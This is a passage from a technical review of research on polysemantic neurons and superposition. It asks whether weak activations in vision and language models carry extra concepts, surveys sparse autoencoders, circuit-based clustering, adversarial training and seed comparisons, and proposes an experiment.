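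There is some evidence that the cutoff removes useful information. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained a linear classifier on the units' values, with and without the autoencoder's activation function. Skipping the function improved ImageNet accuracy for autoencoders with strict penalties. However, skipping it restores negative values as well as weak positive ones. It also makes the units' values weighted sums of the layer's activations, from which a linear classifier can usually recover whatever it could have read from the layer itself. So the lost information was not necessarily in the weak positive values.

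### Features in InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 and found features that were clearer than the neurons they came from. One neuron, which earlier researchers could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and more complex edge patterns. Another neuron, for boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. These are selected examples, and Gorton doesn't claim to show how common such cases are.

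The most detailed example is mixed3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger.

This fits the idea that two separate features share the neuron, but the penalty favours that description whether or not it is correct. Suppose the left curve activates the shared neuron and one other neuron, both at 1. A single unit for this pattern needs a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, while a double-curve unit and a unit for the other neuron need values of 1 each, or 2 in total. A higher penalty puts the second description at a greater disadvantage.

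Some of the new features detect curves at orientations for which InceptionV1 has no dedicated neuron. The layer may represent such a curve by partly activating the neurons for the orientations on either side. If so, these moderate activations carry more information together than separately. But they still represent curves, which supports the graded answer over the view that weak activations carry a second, unrelated concept.

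Features also draw on neurons from different parts of a layer. Most InceptionV1 layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. In a later layer, Bozoukov found that features for animal parts typically drew about 40 to 60% of their representation from the 5×5 branch.

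Neither study shows how much each neuron contributes or how active it is compared with its own maximum. A feature with two weights of 0.7 and one with 50 weights of 0.14 could be split between branches in the same way. The InceptionV1 results therefore show that features share neurons, but not that they use the neurons' weak activations.

### A feature that single neurons barely show

The clearest case of a concept that a layer's strongest activations don't reveal comes from a language model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 units on a layer of 512 neurons. One unit responds to Arabic script. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among its 20 most activating examples, and it had just one. The neuron whose activity correlated best with this unit responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a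 small part.

The feature's direction has length 1, and 27 of its weights are at least 0.1 in absolute value, so it is spread over many neurons. The three largest weights are negative, so the feature lowers those neurons' activations. A neuron can therefore help represent a concept by being less active, which researchers would miss if they looked only for concepts that raise a neuron's weak activations.

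Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model uses it. But Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. Also, the weights alone don't show whether Arabic text falls in the low-activation range of each of the 27 neurons.

### Weak activations of the features themselves

The Arabic feature is also less specific when it is weakly active. Arabic makes up 98% of the text that activates the feature above 5, but only 25% of the text that barely activates it. That 25% is still about 190 times Arabic's share of the training text, which is 0.13%.

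A feature's weak activations can seem unrelated to its concept partly because the test for that concept misses real examples. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, whose weak activations often occurred on text that their automatic test did not recognise as DNA. In nearly all the disagreements they inspected, the text was part of a DNA sequence but contained something, such as a space, that the test did not allow for.

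For a broader check, one of the researchers scored examples from 11 activation levels without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The proposed interpretations fitted the features' stronger activations better than their weaker ones.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the correct one. For example, if the learned feature overlaps by 0.1 with an unrelated feature whose value is 5, it gets a false activation of 0.5. They acknowledge that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". So decomposing a layer into features can leave the same question open about the features' own weak activations.

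There is less evidence from vision. Gorton took example pictures from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation, and describes the five illustrated features as quite interpretable throughout that range. Sampling from intervals is better than showing random pictures above a cutoff. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the pictures that pass a high cutoff lie just above it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples.

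### Grouping pictures by a neuron's inputs

Instead of looking for new directions, one can keep the neuron and ask which inputs activated it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each concept reaches a polysemantic neuron through its own circuit. They take the 100 pictures that activate a neuron k most and compute a contribution for every neuron i in the layer below:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ,

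where aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation and the second factor is how fast aₖ changes with it. If a single set of weights connects the layers, Rᵢ is simply the activation times the weight. Each picture gets a list of these contributions, and a clustering procedure divides the lists into two groups. Each group then counts as a "virtual" neuron.

They applied this to the last hidden layer of three ResNets. One neuron's pictures split into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. As measured with CLIP, the pictures within each group were more alike than when the researchers grouped them by the whole layer's activations. This makes sense, because a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. But for a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, it shouldn't matter whether the picture also contains a boat or an aeroplane.

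The result shows that unrelated concepts can activate a neuron through distinguishable patterns of input. But the procedure always produces the requested number of groups, and a neuron for a single concept can also be activated by several patterns of input. For example, a dog neuron might receive input from a snout detector in one picture and a fur detector in another.

PURE also uses only the strongest activations. Dreyer and colleagues can assign any new picture to the nearest group, but a picture that activates the neuron weakly might not belong to either group.

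### Rewiring a channel

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, go further and change the network's connections. They look for channels in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 that contribute substantially to the scores of at least two categories. For each category, they average the previous layer's contributions to the channel. If the two lists of averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic. Channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, has a similarity of 0.47.

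They then divide the channel's incoming connections into those used mainly for the first concept (A), those used mainly for the second (B) and the rest (S). Three new channels receive the inputs A + S, B + S and S. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives

(A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S,

which is the original input, so the network's predictions stay the same.

The table shows the average activation of each new channel as a percentage of the original channel's, for all the channels they classified as polysemantic.

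| Pictures | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second category | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Removing one set of connections almost eliminates the response to one concept but preserves the response to the other. This is stronger evidence for separate routes than grouping pictures, because it changes the connections. But Hesse and colleagues tested only channels they had already selected for having different inputs, so the result doesn't show that most polysemantic channels work this way.

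They choose pictures by category rather than by activation, so they include weak activations that occur in those categories. But the averages don't separate weak activations from strong ones, and a concept that activates a channel only weakly may add too little to a category's score for the channel to qualify.

Either method could be adapted to test weak activations. Suppose a picture of a car gives a cat neuron an activation of 0.2. If the input comes from a wheel detector that doesn't contribute to the neuron's response to cats, the car activates the neuron through a separate route. If it comes from a cat-eye detector that responds faintly to headlights, the car is only a weak match for a cat. The 0.2 could also be the sum of a positive input of 1.0 and a negative input of −0.8, so researchers would need to examine both kinds of input. Finding a separate route would still not show that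 the network benefits from it.

### When scaling changes the meaning

All of these methods assume that a feature or input pattern means the same thing when it is weak as when it is strong. Black and colleagues question this assumption in their polytope account. Each ReLU neuron in the later layers is either on or off, and the boundaries between these states divide a layer's activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network up to the category scores acts as a single linear function plus a constant. Scaling an activation vector can move it into another polytope, where a different function applies.

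Halving two neurons' activations can remove one signal from the next layer and leave the other. Suppose the activations are 1 and 0.4, and the next layer computes ReLU(a₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(a₂ − 0.1). The results are 0.5 and 0.3. If we halve both activations, the results are 0 and 0.1. Without the subtracted constants, halving the activations would halve both results.

In InceptionV1, Black and colleagues found the most boundaries between regions about halfway between a picture's activation vector and zero. The peak also appeared along random directions, but not in untrained networks. So weakening a whole activation pattern moves it across many boundaries. Their prediction that meaning changes where boundaries are dense was only partly right, because the network's predicted category also often changed when they scaled vectors up, where there were few boundaries. They also found directions that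 kept largely the same meaning across many regions.

One objection is that a feature should keep its meaning when rescaled, at least in a transformer. Transformers normalise a layer's activations before later parts use them, scaling them all up or down together. If meaning depended on overall scale, this step would constantly disrupt it, so training should favour features whose meaning depends on direction. The objection is weaker for networks such as ResNet-50, which do not rescale each picture's activations in this way.

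Normalisation also preserves the ratios between neurons' activations, so a neuron that is weakly active while others are strongly active stays relatively weak. The polytope experiments scaled all the neurons together, so they don't show what happens when only one neuron's activation changes.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

An autoencoder can score well on common tests without finding the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions either stayed at their random starting values or had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

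| Test | Fully trained | Nearly random directions | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Recognising a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

On a test of predicting when a unit is active from a written description, the nearly random version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. So a unit can be interpretable, or useful for editing the output, without pointing in the direction of a feature that the network uses.

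A similarity of 0.8 leaves a direction room to move towards a real feature, though. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a real feature at right angles to that start satisfies the limit. Its overlap with the feature is 0.6, far above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance in this layer's 2,304 dimensions. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows an overlap of only about 0.31, still gave an editing score of 0.68. Full training did help, explaining significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and doing significantly better at recognising concepts in 21 and at editing in 20.

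Korznikov and colleagues also made a small comparison in vision, showing pictures at four activation levels, including weak ones, for rarely active units in trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained units in two of the four layers represented clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random units wasn't always sharp. Comparing against random autoencoders is the right kind of control for claims about weak activations, but they judged the pictures by eye and gave no scores. Their results also make the earlier finding that autoencoder units in CLIP are more monosemantic than its neurons harder to interpret.

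Autoencoders often missed rare features in artificial data where the true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones. In the toy models described earlier, rare features are the most likely to share neurons.

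An autoencoder's features, even interpretable ones, can depend on its random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that features that appeared in several training runs were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well on interpretability. So if one autoencoder finds no car feature behind a cat neuron's weak activations, the network may still have one.

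## Experiments and comparisons that vary the training

The most direct tests change the training, because a trained network doesn't show whether training could have done as well without features sharing neurons. If sharing lowers the loss, there should be less of it when the network has more neurons or when interference between features raises the loss more, and the amount should depend on how rare the features are. If sharing is accidental, it should vary with the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Some sharing should also remain when the network has more neurons than it needs, and networks with less sharing should reach the same loss.

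Some of these predictions overlap. In the model of incidental polysemanticity by Lecomte and colleagues, wider layers also have fewer shared neurons. The seed can also determine which features share neurons even if sharing reduces the loss. For example, storing five equally important features as a pentagon may reduce the loss, but the loss is the same whichever feature is at each corner. The most informative comparison is therefore between the losses of networks with more and less sharing.

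### Equal losses with different amounts of sharing

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found networks with nearly the same loss but very different amounts of neuron sharing between features. Their main task compresses 512 features into 64 input numbers, and a network with a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons has to recover the features. On average, eight features are present at a time. To score a neuron, they present each feature alone at full strength and divide the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations across all features. They count a neuron as monosemantic if its score is above 0.999.

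This score is sensitive to weak activations. A neuron that outputs 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another gets 0.99, so it doesn't count as monosemantic. But the score doesn't show whether a polysemantic neuron's extra activations are weak or strong.

Networks trained with high learning rates (larger steps of gradient descent) had many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Starting the neurons' biases at about −1 produced mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate tested, with no increase in loss. Much of the sharing of neurons between features in the other networks was therefore unnecessary and depended on the path that training took.

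The networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than the more polysemantic ones when they had 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly lower losses when they had more than 512. This fits the view that having concepts share neurons helps when there are too few neurons, although there was no clear difference in the smallest networks, with 16 to 128 neurons.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 neurons that responded to many features. When Jermyn and colleagues changed the number of input dimensions, the number of these neurons stayed close to it. Together the neurons computed a linear correction to the output, so their responding to many features seems to be useful.

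Making features more common increased sharing, the reverse of what Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models. The results probably differ because the input here is already compressed. With about 128 features present at once in 64 numbers, the network couldn't recover them separately, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons without adding weights. They trained a network for 25 epochs (passes through the data), then split each neuron into two or four, dividing its incoming weights between them. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of weights constant. Then they trained the split network and the original for another 25 epochs.

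In one test, the network had to detect whether all four variables in any of eight groups were true. With eight neurons, it was correct 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when the split kept each group's variables together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Even a random split might help. If each input goes to either half of a split neuron with equal probability, the chance that all eight inputs of two groups end up in the same half is 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128, so very few neurons still receive both groups in full. But the chance that any one group stays together is also only 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. With eight original neurons, about a third of the groups would have no neuron that receives all four variables, which could explain why the random split did worse.

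Splitting also raised accuracy on several image datasets, mostly with CLIP's embeddings as the input. The gains shrank as the layer got wider, but less so when the number of categories grew with it. One would expect this if features share neurons because the network has too few to give each feature its own. Random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features, perhaps because the estimates were poor.

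Kong and colleagues measured overlap between neurons' weights, not their weak activations. They report that the weights became less similar, but some of this follows automatically from the split. Two halves of the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their similarity is zero. Splitting each neuron in two at random should roughly halve the average similarity between neurons before any further training. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, although it could also come from having more ReLUs, which let a network compute more complicated functions. Against that explanation, networks with just as many neurons and weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse.

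### Suppressing small activations during training

*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) reports the vision experiment that comes closest to restricting weak activations during training. The researchers trained small networks, of the kind used on phones and other low-power devices, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They compared versions with and without SoLU, the activation function in which large values suppress small ones, at the end of each block of layers.

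| Type of block | Normalisation | Drop in accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetv2 and v3 | Batch | Nearly 50% |
| MobileNetv2 and v3 | Layer | 17% |
| MobileNeXt | Batch | 42% |
| MobileNeXt | Layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | Batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | About 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the networks with large drops depend on interference. But changing only the normalisation reduced MobileNeXt's drop from 42% to 4%, so the test may partly measure how well SoLU works with batch normalisation. SoLU also suppresses negative values and graded evidence as well as extra concepts, so a large drop does not establish that a network stores useful concepts in small activations.

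The small drops are ambiguous too. Hollard and colleagues put layer normalisation after SoLU, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that this kind of rescaling lets a network keep using superposition in its smaller activations. A ConvNeXt network with SoLU could therefore still be using small activations to carry extra concepts.

The study measured sharing by computing the overlap between whole feature maps. Most maps overlapped little in both ConvNeXt and the original MobileNetv3, although SoLU greatly reduced MobileNetv3's accuracy and barely affected ConvNeXt's. This measure therefore doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, and the study doesn't identify which concepts, if any, the small activations carried.

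### Raising the cost of interference

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too slight for people to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Overlap between features can make such attacks easier. In the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the reading of feature i before the bias and ReLU is Σⱼ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ). If an attacker can change the inputs by a total length of λ, the largest possible change in this reading is

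λ√(Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²).

For a direction of length 1, the square of this is λ²/Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the feature capacity defined earlier. A feature with a third of a dimension can therefore have three times the squared error of one with a whole dimension. This agrees well with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose networks became more than three times as vulnerable when superposition formed. Vulnerability also closely followed the number of features per dimension.

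Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to fool the network to the training data, makes interference more harmful to performance during training. If the amount of sharing reflects a balance between its benefits and harms, adversarial training should reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training. However, adversarial training might also remove accidental sharing, so the reduction doesn't show that the sharing was useful before.

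Gorton and Lewis also compared ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active units reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But those activations might be easier to reconstruct because robust models ignore fine textures. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the alternative explanations.

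Attacked pictures activated more autoencoder units than clean ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active units rose from 126 to 351 under the stronger of two attacks. This count includes weakly active autoencoder units, but neither the count nor the reconstruction error shows what the weak activations of the network's own neurons represent.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap by making networks drop vulnerable features. In one experiment with the same kind of toy network, 30 features had values up to 6 and the other 70 up to 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Networks with ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

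Elimadi's experiment made the features themselves weak, not their effects on particular neurons, so it isn't direct evidence about weak activations. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because an attack could be nearly five times as large as the strongest value of a weak feature. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, which works out at about 0.9 when features are absent 90% of the time. Still, the result suggests comparing ordinary vision networks with robust versions of the same networks. If concepts in the weak range of the ordinary networks are similarly fragile, the robust versions should have fewer of them.

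Adversarial training can either raise or lower the number of features. Bereska and colleagues applied their entropy-based measure to networks trained on three image datasets, varying the number of categories and neurons. Adversarial training raised the number of effective features up to twofold with two categories, but generally lowered it with ten, by as much as 60%. The narrowest single-layer networks lost effective features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten categories.

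The early layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. The rise in the deepest layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its usual width. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain defensive features, while those without it lose features. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because the same network has less spare capacity on ImageNet's 1,000 categories than on CIFAR-10's ten.

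But a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more features, because the count also rises when the same features become more equally active. The measure also doesn't examine the weak activations of individual neurons.

The same measure gives some support to the role of sparsity. Small transformers used about 12 effective features to reverse sequences and about 10 to sort them. When Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions below that, the networks lost features and eventually failed instead of storing more features than they had dimensions. These tasks probably need most features on every input, so features have little room to share dimensions without interfering with each other.

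They also found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half in networks trained on a logic task, most sharply in narrow networks. Perhaps each feature took up more neurons and left less room for others, as the earlier example with 25 neurons suggests. But they did not check whether those neurons responded weakly.

### Repeating the training with other seeds

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their seeds. With 64 features and 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, so the amount of sharing was similar, but they grouped different features on the same neuron. Almost every neuron's weights correlated below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network.

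Longon and colleagues also compared pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. In the deeper layers of both architectures, sparse autoencoder units matched better across seeds than the original neurons did. This would make sense if the networks had similar features in different combinations. In an intermediate layer of ResNet50, however, the autoencoder units matched less well than the neurons. Because the researchers used whole activations and couldn't observe the real networks' feature directions, their results don't show whether the weak range varies.

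The combinations may not be purely random, though. *Signal in the Noise* found that two small language models shared interference patterns, and that these patterns partly carried over to larger models from other families. This is further evidence against pure chance, but it concerns interference between features, not the weak activations of neurons, and it doesn't show that the shared patterns lower the loss.

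The training data could produce such similarities. Shi and colleagues describe toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues in which attacks designed for one network also worked on another with a different seed. The attacks' success rate on the other network rose from 5% to 98% as correlations between the inputs increasingly determined how the features were arranged. Language models learn from similar text, so they might also arrange some of their features similarly.

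### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied both seed and width in a vision network and tracked which concepts appear in each neuron's weak range. One could train 40 ResNet-18 networks, with ten seeds at each of four widths. For each neuron, researchers would collect the inputs that produce activations above zero but below, say, 30% of the neuron's 99.9th-percentile activation. They would then test which concepts appear in those inputs more often than chance, using random directions in the same layer as a control.

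Researchers would have to match neurons across seeds by what activates them strongly, because a neuron's position in the layer is arbitrary. General measures of similarity would not be enough. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that common measures depend on how the feature directions overlap, so networks with the same features can look different. It would be better to test whether neurons that respond strongly to cats also tend to respond weakly to cars across networks.

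| What the weak range holds | Expected result in wider layers | Expected result across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra concepts that lower the loss | Few remain once there is room for every feature | Some unrelated pairs may recur |
| Extra concepts left by chance | They become rarer gradually | Unrelated pairs recur only at chance level |
| Weaker evidence for the main concept | Little change | Related concepts recur |
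| Noise | No concept beats the random directions | No concept beats the random directions |

Suppose there are 100 equally likely weak concepts, and a cat neuron in the first network has "car" as its weak concept. The matching neuron in each of the other nine networks has a 1% chance of sharing it by luck. At least two of the nine would do so only about 0.3% of the time. But in a layer of 512 neurons, one or two would still pass this test by luck, so researchers would need to look at the whole layer. They would also need to exclude concepts that often appear in the same pictures.

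The effect of width is harder to interpret, because a wider network may learn more features and use the extra neurons to represent them. Varying the number of categories as well, as Kong and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of the number of features from that of the number of neurons.

To test whether the extra concepts are useful, one could train a second set of networks whose neurons output zero below a cutoff, and compare the two sets' losses at each width. Varying only the seeds and widths would not show this. The cutoff would also remove weaker evidence for a neuron's main concept, so a higher loss at a single width could have either cause. But if networks use the weak range because they have too few neurons, the difference in loss should shrink as the layers get wider. If they mainly use it for graded evidence of the main concept, much of the difference should remain.
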